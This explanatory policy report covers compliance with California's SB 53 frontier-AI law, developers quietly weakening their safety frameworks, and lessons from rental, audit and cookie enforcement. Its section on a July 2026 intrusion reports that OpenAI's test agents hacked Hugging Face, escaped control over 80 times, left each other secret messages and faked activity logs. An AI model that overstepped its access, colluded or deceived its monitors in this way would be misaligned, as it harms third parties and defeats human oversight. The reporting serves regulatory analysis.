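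Outsiders can't check whether companies meet the two confidential duties, because California's public records law does not apply to incident reports or summaries of internal risk assessments. A company with no known report may have had nothing to report, reported in confidence or broken the law. This is a stronger form of null compliance than in New York, where an applicant or researcher could at least look for an audit. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and combined.

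### What the frameworks contain

Outside researchers have evaluated the content of frameworks as well as whether they exist. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve developers against 65 criteria, in what Zhu describes as the most thorough assessment so far.

A score of this kind doesn't measure legal compliance. For example, SB 53 requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to outside evaluation. A developer could write that it invites outside evaluators whenever it considers them useful. That might satisfy the law, but a researcher looking for a firm commitment to independent testing would give it a low score. Conversely, a company with an impressive framework would score well even if it violated SB 53 by ignoring that framework.

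Scores also go out of date when a developer replaces its framework. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, which assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year, warned in 2026 that many of them were quietly walking back safety commitments. Testing that claim requires comparing each version of a framework with the next, as Zhu did.

### How developers revise their frameworks

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from seven developers. A commitment is any statement that the developer will do something, however weakly worded. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds them, what they will disclose or what follows from the result. Zhu then read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and asked whether a reader would learn from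 it that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

Developers published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which the developers fully identified 140 (36%). For another 134 (34%), they named the commitment or its general type but did not explain how it had changed. They did not mention the other 118 (30%). Under Zhu's strict test, which requires full identification, 64% of the material changes were "silent". Under the lenient test, which accepts a general mention, 30% were.

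Both figures leave out the four revisions by xAI, which published no account of any of them. Those revisions contained 88 material changes. Counting all 88 as unidentified would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and including those lowers the share to about 48% of all material changes. The count gives every change equal weight, so dropping an important safeguard counts the same as softening a minor one.

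Developers failed to fully identify 70% of the commitments they weakened, compared with 52% of those they strengthened. In one revision, Google DeepMind changed its threshold for models that speed up AI research. The old version referred to substantial acceleration from the rates of 2020 to 2024 and gave a doubling as an example. The new one refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", which is much harder to test. The announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, since changelog writers may simply be keen on the new parts.

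Six of the twelve revisions produced a version dated 2026, when SB 53 was already in force.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Not fully identified | Not identified at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% |
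| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | No account | No account |

Meta's revision looks different from Anthropic's because 57 of its 81 changes were new commitments. For the five 2026 revisions with an account of the changes, developers failed to fully identify 67% of material changes, compared with 60% for the three earlier ones. There is no sign that SB 53 made developers more open, and eight revisions are too few to show that it made them less open.

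None of these percentages is a violation rate, because SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, not to list the changes. A developer could weaken ten commitments and publish one paragraph explaining that it made its rules more flexible because the old ones were impractical. The strict test could count all ten changes as silent, even though the paragraph might satisfy the law. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice does ask for a changelog, but Zhu argues that a general description would satisfy that too.

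xAI's June 2026 revision is more likely to be a violation, because the company published neither a changelog nor an announcement explaining it. If SB 53 covers xAI and the changes were material under the law, the company had to publish a justification within 30 days. It may have done so in a document that Zhu did not count as an explanation of the revision. SB 53 also does not define "material modification" and applies the term to the framework as a whole, so a change that Zhu classified as material might not be material under the law.

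It can be unclear which document the law applies to. Anthropic has both a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, and the framework follows SB 53's wording on justifications almost exactly. If Anthropic relies on the framework to comply with SB 53, weakening the policy might not require it to publish a justification. The framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changelog against them. Zhu also found nine cases in which developers replaced a file without giving it a new version label, and two of those replacements contained material changes.

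A system based on Anthropic's Claude first coded all 710 entries in the study, and Zhu then reviewed the less certain ones and every later disagreement. No other person coded the documents independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries and almost always agreed with Zhu's final codes on whether a change was material. They agreed 76% of the time on whether the developer had announced the change fully, partly or not at all, and 94% of the time when the choice was only between some mention and none. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64%, which depends on how much detail a reader expects. The 64% also falls to 49% if the unit is a section of the framework instead of a single commitment.

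Anthropic has shown that a clearer account is possible. For five of its seven revisions, it published a redline, a copy of the framework with every edit marked. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the written summaries published with it did not fully identify two of them. But Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

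### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 was that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI released the model without safeguards the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53 and other laws on frontier AI safety.

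The dispute depends on what OpenAI's own framework requires. OpenAI violated SB 53 if the framework required those safeguards for every model rated "high" and OpenAI left them out, but not if it required them only under a further condition that the model did not meet. New York employers have similar discretion when they decide how much weight a hiring score carries. An AI developer has more, because it also writes the rule and can reword a disputed sentence in the next version.

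OpenAI's public statement about its compliance would be hard to challenge as a separate violation. SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making a materially false statement about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A court could therefore reject OpenAI's reading of the framework and still find that the company's statement was lawful.

The Midas Project could not sue under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. The Attorney General sued OpenAI nine months later, but that case centred on a different event and has not settled who was right about GPT-5.3-Codex.

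In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls, because an upcoming model, Astra, had crossed one of the company's safety thresholds, the critical threshold for cyberattacks, Fortune reported. SB 53 is meant to bring about this kind of conduct, though the evidence for it here comes from the company.

### Why the July intrusion was not reportable

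On 21 July 2026, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. At the Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require someone to have been hurt or a catastrophe to have happened:

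- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour.

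No injuries were reported at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined that category's conditions shortly after OpenAI's disclosure. They thought the intrusion arguably fell outside the exception for tests, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to see whether its agents would attack a real company. They were less sure about deception, since it was not yet public whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. They doubted most that the intrusion had increased catastrophic risk, because its costs were limited and it caused no injuries, let alone mass casualties.

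In late August, after Snow had spoken, a report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the deception condition much easier to meet. The case for reporting would then depend mainly on whether the intrusion demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not explain how to judge that. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

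Under the state's interpretation of SB 53, OpenAI complied with the incident-reporting duty without filing anything about the July intrusion. Mission Local says the law did not cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. If no reportable incident has happened, a compliance rate can't be calculated because its denominator is zero. The first annual report in 2027 could contain no incidents and still be accurate.

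The threshold also makes it risky to treat a low number of reports as good news. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would require the developer to report it as stolen weights only if someone was injured as a result. Arnold and Llerena argue that the definition requires developers to know too much before they report. Developers would often need to investigate to find out whether a model was deceptive or showed greater catastrophic risk.

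### The Attorney General's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws rather than SB 53. The unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law deals with interference with rights that a community shares.

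The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of the SB 53 duty to follow a published framework. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support the unfair competition claim, since the unfair competition law covers unlawful practices, but the state is not seeking SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million. It is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

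The older laws offer the state more remedies than SB 53, whose penalty clause provides only for fines. Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The state also doesn't have to prove under these laws that the intrusion was a critical safety incident. The size of any penalty will depend on what the court counts as one violation. Each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents against it, or $2.5 billion if the court counted each of a million misled users.

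The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's dealings with the state. The complaint says the company recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, or about a third. This is a rate of voluntary disclosure, and it would be a compliance rate only if SB 53 or another law had required OpenAI to publish all of the incidents. The state reads SB 53 as not requiring a report on even the most serious known incident.

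Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the claim that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the Attorney General had trouble getting details even with subpoena powers, and SB 53 would not have supplied them. Even for a reportable incident, the law requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

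OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI would keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office. No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations.

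Four campaign groups prepared a separate case that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the unfair competition law. Private groups can sue under that law but cannot seek penalties under SB 53.

### Proposed changes and similar laws

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the July intrusion. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits of developers' safety practices, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

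SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The department has no similar duty to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which was the one that mattered in July, so the legislature would have to act on its own to broaden it. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report stolen models and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and want regulators to have the power to revise the list of reportable events. Zhu proposes a narrower amendment on frameworks that would require developers to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, for which a redline would be enough.

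New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's SB 53. A developer that had no duty under SB 53 to report the July intrusion would probably have had none under those laws either.

A court case in California could affect all three. SpaceXAI is challenging AB 2013, a separate California law that requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it violates the constitutional right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could undermine other disclosure laws, even if SpaceXAI loses. The same argument could be made against SB 53's public duties, which also require companies to publish information about their models.

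## Which enforcement designs raised compliance

Compliance rose fastest under two designs. In one, a third party such as a platform, manufacturer or bank acted as a gatekeeper and refused to serve anyone who had not complied. In the other, a regulator ran a sweep, checking every firm on a fixed list and setting a deadline. There is little sign that compliance rose where regulators waited for complaints or let firms decide for themselves whether a rule applied.

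The evidence for this ranking is uneven. Researchers have tested only one of the designs below in a randomised experiment, and the largest rises in compliance come from before-and-after counts with no comparison group.

| Design | Case | Change in compliance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper refuses service | San Francisco rentals, 2017–18 | Airbnb listings fell from 8,740 to 4,191 as unregistered hosts came off the site | Before-and-after |
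| Gatekeeper refuses service | New York rentals, 2023–26 | Listings fell by 80% to 92%, but 27% of approved listings break the rules | Before-and-after |
| Gatekeeper supplies data | Chicago rentals, 2016–18 | Listings fell 16.4% relative to other cities | Comparison with three cities |
| Auditors assigned, paid centrally and checked | Gujarat factories, 2009–11 | 29% of readings were false passes under the old system, about 5% under the new one | Experiment |
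| Sweep with a deadline | British cookie rules, 2025 | Passing websites rose from 415 to 979 of 1,000 | Before-and-after, from the regulator |
| Licence or registration that the state can withdraw | Self-driving cars in California, 2016 | The one known company testing without a permit stopped within a week | Before-and-after, one firm |
| Compliance built in by suppliers | Cookie banners, 2024 | 65% of Shopify's banners passed, against 8% of CookieYes's | Comparison of different customers |
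| Complaint-driven enforcement | New York hiring audits, 2023–25 | Unknown; the city received two complaints in two years | No measure of change |
| Disclosure with scope discretion | New York hiring audits, 2023 | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit; the true rate is unknown | Single count |

The third column mixes different measures. A fall in rental listings, for example, shows that illegal supply shrank, but not how many hosts began to follow the law.

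### Short-term rentals in San Francisco

Cities that restrict short-term rentals have thousands of hosts to watch but only a few booking platforms. San Francisco began registering hosts in February 2015. San Francisco Planning's *Short-Term Rental Regulations* describes compliance in that period as "very limited". The city pursued hosts one property at a time, which had little effect on the total number of illegal rentals.

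In 2016 San Francisco required platforms to remove illegal listings. Airbnb and HomeAway sued, and a settlement took effect in 2017. It required every host to register within 240 days and the platforms to give the city regular data on their listings, according to the City Attorney's *Deal protects homes, clears way for city enforcement*.

Airbnb's listings in San Francisco fell by 52% between August 2017 and January 2018. Listings across the main rental sites fell by 55%, according to Marina Times. Digital Trends' *Airbnb purges half of its San Francisco listings overnight* reports that Airbnb removed 4,760 listings from September onwards, 2,080 of them on the night before the deadline.

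The deadline also brought a surge of applications, because hosts had lost most of their rental income. By autumn 2019 San Francisco had 2,450 valid certificates and was rejecting about 30% of applications because the applicant did not appear to live in the home for at least 275 days a year.

An Airbnb spokesman said in January 2018 that every San Francisco listing on the site was "in full compliance with the rules", according to Revenue Hub's *San Francisco A leaner vacation rentals market*. The listings were at most formally compliant, because the settlement let hosts keep renting while the city considered their applications. More than 1,000 applications were pending in autumn 2019. San Francisco Planning estimated that this arrangement let a few hundred homes operate as tourist accommodation.

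### New York's Local Law 18

New York is a cleaner test of gatekeeping, because the city changed how it enforced its rules much more than what they allowed. Since the late 1960s, residents have been allowed to host paying guests for less than 30 days only if they stay in the home and host no more than two. The city estimates that the big platforms still carried 60,000 illegal listings in 2018.

New York City's Local Law 18, adopted in January 2022, requires hosts to register and bars platforms from processing bookings for unregistered hosts. The city began enforcing it in September 2023 and focused first on the platforms, according to the Mayor's Office of Special Enforcement's *Registration Law*.

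Shortly before that, Airbnb estimated that it had nearly 15,000 listings in New York. The city had received about 3,250 applications and approved 257, according to Fortune (2023). A year later, listings had fallen by more than 80% (Lung, 2024, *Airbnb asks NYC to roll back short-term rental law*). Airbnb puts the eventual fall at about 92% in *New report finds NYC’s short-term rental law takes toll on outer boroughs*. Airbnb opposes the law and uses the figure to argue that the law has hurt the city without making housing cheaper.

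Registrations grew much more slowly than listings fell. The NYC Mayor's Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host* (2026) gives just over 3,500 active hosts in June 2026. That is 23% of Airbnb's 15,000 listings, 16% of the 22,000 listings that Skift (2023) gives for the summer before enforcement, and 9% of the 38,000 listings on a single site at the start of 2023, the baseline in the Office's *New Report Sheds Fresh Light* (2025). These percentages are rough because one host can have several listings and the baselines may include lawful longer stays. On any of these baselines, though, most of the rise in compliance came from hosts leaving the short-term market, as it did when crypto licensing took effect in Europe.

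Some of those hosts may have left because the city was slow to review applications. It had approved 257 of 3,250 applications, so many people who wanted to comply could not do so by the deadline. Review times later fell to less than a week, but the city approved only 40% of the applications it received in the year to June 2025.

### What the platforms do not check

Platforms in New York have to confirm that a host's registration is valid before they process a booking, but they don't have to check that the listing still describes a legal rental. So a host can register a spare room for two guests and then edit the listing to offer the whole apartment.

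In June 2025 the city estimated that about 20% of registered listings had returned to illegal activity of this kind, and it sent warnings to about 500 hosts (NYC Mayor's Office of Special Enforcement, *New York City Steps Up Enforcement of Illegal Short-Term Rental Activity*). By April 2026 the estimate had risen to 27% (Wahi, 2026, *1 in 4 Approved NYC Airbnbs Now Operates Illegally*), though closer inspection could explain part of the increase. Formal compliance among hosts on the platforms should be close to 100%, while substantive compliance is about 73%.

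Some hosts may never have intended to follow the rules. *New York City Sues Landlord*, from the NYC Mayor's Office of Special Enforcement, describes a lawsuit alleging that a landlord and several associates obtained six registrations with false documents, then altered the listings to advertise entire apartments or accept more than two guests. By June 2026 the city had revoked 17 registrations, all for false statements in applications.

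A listing can also stay up after its licence lapses. In Philadelphia, 1,327 of 3,734 Airbnb listings (36%) had inactive, expired or ineligible licences in 2026, according to the City Controller's *City Controller Finds One-Third of Short-Term Rentals Cannot Be Matched* (2026).

Regular data from platforms could catch such changes. Wahi contrasts New York's check at booking with an EU regulation that has required platforms to send authorities monthly data on each listing since May 2026. A California law now lets cities demand similar records. It is too early to know whether either law keeps more hosts within the rules.

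### Chicago and the value of platform data

Chicago offers better evidence on cause because researchers could compare it with cities that had not changed their rules. The city passed a registration law in June 2016 and began receiving data directly from platforms in March 2017. *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation* (Jin, Wagman and Zhong, 2024) compares Chicago's Airbnb listings with those in three other large American cities between January 2016 and May 2018.

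Active listings in Chicago fell by 16.4% relative to the other cities, but the effect became statistically significant only after the city began receiving listing data. Hosts with one or two properties started to withdraw as soon as the law passed. Professional hosts, who had three or more, started only when the city could see their listings. They were also more likely to switch to stays of at least 31 days, which the short-term rules did not cover.

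This difference matters for rules aimed at companies, because an amateur may comply when the law changes, while a business that knows the rules better can wait to see whether anyone can check. Data-sharing also appears to matter. Jin and colleagues cite a study by Garz and Schneider, which found that an agreement to share data on hosts' revenue with a tax authority reduced the probability that a listing stayed on offer by 14%.

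Listings fell much less in Chicago than in New York, but Chicago was not trying to remove most rentals. It let hosts rent out whole homes if they registered, followed safety rules and paid a tax. An enforcement design can work well without causing a large fall in listings if most of them can become legal.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Platforms can check a registration number, but many rules depend on someone examining what a firm does. Governments often leave this to private auditors, whom the firm chooses and pays. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

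Factories with high pollution potential there had to submit an audit every year. Under the existing rules, an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, when a proper one typically cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

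The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
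- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants that had stayed in it. Auditors had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found 59% above it. In 29% of readings across all pollutants, the auditor reported a level within the limit when the true level was above it.

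The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where they were assigned and checked, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing worse auditors with better ones. Counting the audits filed would have shown almost none of this improvement. In the second year, 70% of plants in the new system submitted an audit, against 64% in the old one, a difference that could be due to chance.

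Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of that gap, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit was 57% in the old system and less than three percentage points higher in the new one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

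The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions in pollution. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it took severe action in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to lose from an honest audit.

### What carries over to audits of AI developers

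The lesson about conflicts of interest applies most directly to frontier AI. New York employers choose and pay the auditors of their hiring software, and SB 53 leaves it to AI developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. Like the Gujarat auditors, an evaluator who hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to avoid an embarrassing result. Paying evaluators from a common fund, financed by a levy on developers, would weaken that incentive without requiring any new technical method.

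Randomly assigning evaluators to frontier AI developers would be harder than assigning auditors was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all certified to take the same measurements. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model, and they need time to learn each developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for markets where getting to know a client is expensive. With so few evaluators, a regulator might have to choose by competence and rule out those with financial ties to the developer.

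Repeat checks work only if two people can measure the same thing in the same way. The Gujarat engineers sampled the same chimney or waste pipe, usually within a couple of weeks. If a developer had kept the model version and records, a second evaluator could similarly check whether the developer ran a test it had described, or whether a security control was switched on. But two honest experts could disagree about whether a model's overall risk is acceptable, so paying evaluators to agree might only teach them to guess each other's answers.

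The experiment tested random assignment, central funding, repeat checks and pay for accuracy together, so it doesn't show how well central funding would work without random assignment or repeat checks. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered. More accurate audits reduced pollution only at plants that expected severe penalties. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation may not be severe for a large AI developer, so an accurate audit might improve what the public knows without changing what the company does.

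### Licences, sweeps and suppliers

A regulator can withdraw a firm's licence, a penalty the firm feels immediately. California's actions against Uber and Cruise show that withdrawing permission can stop a particular firm, but two cases can't show how much the threat improves other firms' conduct. The threat also influences only firms that want to stay in the market. Most European crypto firms never obtained a licence, so the main visible effect of the EU's licensing deadline was to make their business there unlawful.

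The British cookie sweep had the largest measured rise in the compliance rate itself. The regulator had a fixed list of websites, so it could calculate the share that complied, and its test was easy enough to repeat. Each firm also learned that the regulator had already checked its website. In the deterrence model, this raises the chance of detection to nearly one before the firm decides whether to comply.

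New York's Local Law 97, which limits greenhouse gas emissions from large buildings, requires owners to file reports. Hoodline reported that about 93% of covered private properties had filed. The city's buildings department knows which buildings the law covers, so it can contact the owners who have not filed, and it plans to issue summonses to those who still do not file.

That 93% can't be compared with the 4.6% of employers who had posted a hiring audit, because nobody knows how many employers needed one. The contrast does show that a regulator can more easily tell who must comply when a law defines its scope by something outsiders can check.

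Suppliers can make compliance the easiest option, as drone makers did by building in remote identification. Cookie banner suppliers did not always do this, but two of them developed compliant templates for Britain during the regulator's sweep. Relying on suppliers may therefore work best when a regulator also applies pressure.

Complaints work badly when the people affected can't see the violation, as the State Comptroller's audit of New York's hiring law suggests. Cookie complaints seem to have worked better, because the campaign group noyb could test websites itself and complain about hundreds at once. Organised groups that can test for violations may therefore raise compliance where a helpline can't.

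### Inspections, fines and the chance of detection

Environmental economists have studied inspections and penalties for decades, mostly at large polluting plants. *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) concluded that inspections and penalties reduce emissions as well as violations. In *Written Testimony prepared for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, Shimshack (2019) said that both inspections and fines improve later conduct at the plant inspected or fined and at other plants in the same jurisdiction.

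Economists call the effect on other firms general deterrence. A manager who hears that a neighbouring plant has paid a fine may conclude that the regulator is serious. Research on Canadian pulp and paper mills in the late 1980s, cited by Shimshack and Ward (2002), found that discharges fell in response to both inspections and the threat of them. The rise in reject buttons on French websites after penalties against Google and Meta is consistent with general deterrence.

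General deterrence probably fades. According to *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007), a review for the EPA, research also suggests, but has not established, that a regulator's reputation for toughness decays over time and influences only some firms. If so, one famous fine will not keep an industry compliant for long, and regulators will need to repeat their sweeps.

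These reviews do not settle whether the chance of detection matters more than the size of the fine. Shimshack's 2007 review reports only that inspections, administrative fines and criminal cases seem to have different effects. Chicago and Gujarat are more informative because detection improved in both places under existing rules. Professional hosts in Chicago responded when the city obtained data, nine months after the law passed. In Gujarat, severe penalties had not been enough while the audits were unreliable. The regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of plants in the year before the experiment, yet more than 40% of the engineers' readings under the old audit system were above the limit.

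Better detection was not enough by itself either. Suppose honest audits raise the Gujarat regulator's chance of detecting a violation from 20% to 80%. If it takes severe action against 10% of the plants it finds slightly over the limit, such a plant's risk of severe action rises from 2% to 8%. If it takes severe action against 70% of the dirtiest plants it finds, their risk rises from 14% to 56%. The same improvement in detection gives the dirtiest plants a much stronger reason to change, as the deterrence model predicts. Improving detection will usually help a regulator with heavy penalties more than one with trivial penalties, which will gain little from it.

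*Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* (Alm and Shimshack, 2014) concluded that deterrence can't fully account for how firms behave and that regulators need other tools as well. Knowledge of the rules is one factor. A survey of Danish livestock farmers found compliance 28% higher among those who knew the rules well (described in Shimshack's 2007 review). Some of the British website owners may have made changes after a letter simply because they had not understood what the law required.

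Shimshack testified in 2019 that advice, voluntary programmes and disclosure can help when a regulator adds them to inspections and penalties, but not as replacements. The British regulator's letters came with the prospect of an investigation, whereas New York backed its "education-first" approach to hiring software with very little enforcement.

### Whether compliance was already rising

Regulators choose when to act, and may do so when an industry is already improving. Comparing compliance before and after would then overstate the regulator's effect, because the industry would have improved anyway. This concern applies to the first EU training-data summaries from large AI developers.

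A gradual trend is a weak explanation for some other changes, given their speed and timing. Airbnb removed 2,080 San Francisco listings in a single night because a deadline fell the next day, which no gradual trend could produce. The British cookie sweep also far outpaced the general European trend. Something about the campaign must have mattered in both cases, though a count of this kind can't show which part.

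Another weakness of sweeps is that some failures correct themselves. Imagine 1,000 websites that each fail a test at random one month in four. A regulator tests them all and writes to the 250 that fail. The next month about 188 of those 250 will pass, a success rate of 75%, even if the letters had no effect. Cookie banner designs are much more stable, so chance is unlikely to explain a 96% success rate. But chance could explain much of the improvement in conduct that varies from day to day, such as flying a drone too high.

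Selection can also make enforcement look less effective than it is, because inspectors usually visit the firms they suspect. Regulators may also be more lenient with some firms. Shimshack and Ward cite evidence that regulators took fewer actions against steel mills that were more likely to close. The Gujarat study avoids these problems because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. The Chicago study avoids some of them, but the city chose to regulate, and another difference between Chicago and the three comparison cities could have affected its listings.

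### Activity that moves out of sight or abroad

A strict design can reduce the violations that a regulator counts by pushing them elsewhere. Within weeks of New York's deadline, hosts were advertising on Craigslist and in Facebook groups. Others used Houfy, which connects guests with hosts but doesn't process payments, according to Marketplace's *As New York cracks down on rentals, Airbnb hosts go underground* (2023). A law that forbids platforms to process unregistered bookings restricts a site much less if it doesn't process any bookings.

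Nobody has measured the size of this hidden market. San Francisco Planning thought in 2019 that most short-term rentals still went through online platforms, but a city office would have trouble seeing the offline ones. Hidden rentals are harder to find and book, so they probably did not replace all the lost listings.

New York would have fewer illegal rentals than in August 2023 even if many hosts now rent in secret. Suppose that nearly all of the 15,000 listings that month were illegal, that each of today's 3,500 registered hosts has one listing, and that another 3,000 hosts each rent out one home in secret. With 27% of registered listings breaking the rules, about 2,555 of 6,500 rentals would be legal, a compliance rate of 39%. But the number of illegal rentals would have fallen by nearly three quarters, from almost 15,000 to about 3,900.

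Hosts who switch to longer stays, by contrast, have lawfully left the rule's scope. In January 2018 Airbnb had 2,480 San Francisco listings that were exempt because they rented for more than 30 days, though some may always have done so. Whether switching serves the law's purpose depends on who moves in, since a month-long visitor takes up a home just as a weekend guest does.

A company, unlike an apartment, can move its work to another jurisdiction. Uber took its cars to Arizona, and crypto exchanges can serve European customers from another continent. Activity can also shift between jurisdictions when firms stay put. In his 2019 testimony, Shimshack described research with Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric on what they call "enforcement leakage" under the US Clean Water Act. When one state enforced the law more strictly, competitors in other states had a reason to produce more, and their extra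 pollution offset some of the reduction. Shimshack concluded that enforcement may need more coordination between states or at the national level.

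## What past rates suggest for frontier AI duties

A forecaster can start from a base rate, which is the compliance rate in a set of similar past cases (the reference class), and then adjust it for stated differences. For frontier AI developers, choosing the reference class is the hard part, because measured compliance rates for new technology rules range from about 5% to 99%.

### Choosing a reference class

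Frontier developers are few, large and well known, like robotaxi companies. They also resemble crypto exchanges and websites because they sell software that they can change quickly and offer across borders.

| Reference class | Test | Share passing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies known to be testing self-driving cars in California, December 2016 | Held a testing permit | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Robotaxi services in California, 2026 | Held a passenger permit | 5 of 5, or 5 of 6 if Tesla counts |
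| EU crypto firms, July 2026 | Held a licence | 281 of 1,343 (21%) |
| European websites with a cookie banner, 2024 | Met minimal banner rules | 25,789 of 169,901 (15%) |
| New York employers, late 2023 | Had posted a hiring audit | 18 of 391 (4.6%), with an unknown number exempt |

A forecaster who used the self-driving companies as the comparison would expect about 95% of AI developers to comply, while one who used the crypto firms would expect 21%. A forecaster who averaged the two would still have to choose how much weight to give each. Putting 90% of the weight on the self-driving companies produces a forecast of 88%, equal weights produce 58%, and putting 90% on the crypto firms produces 28%.

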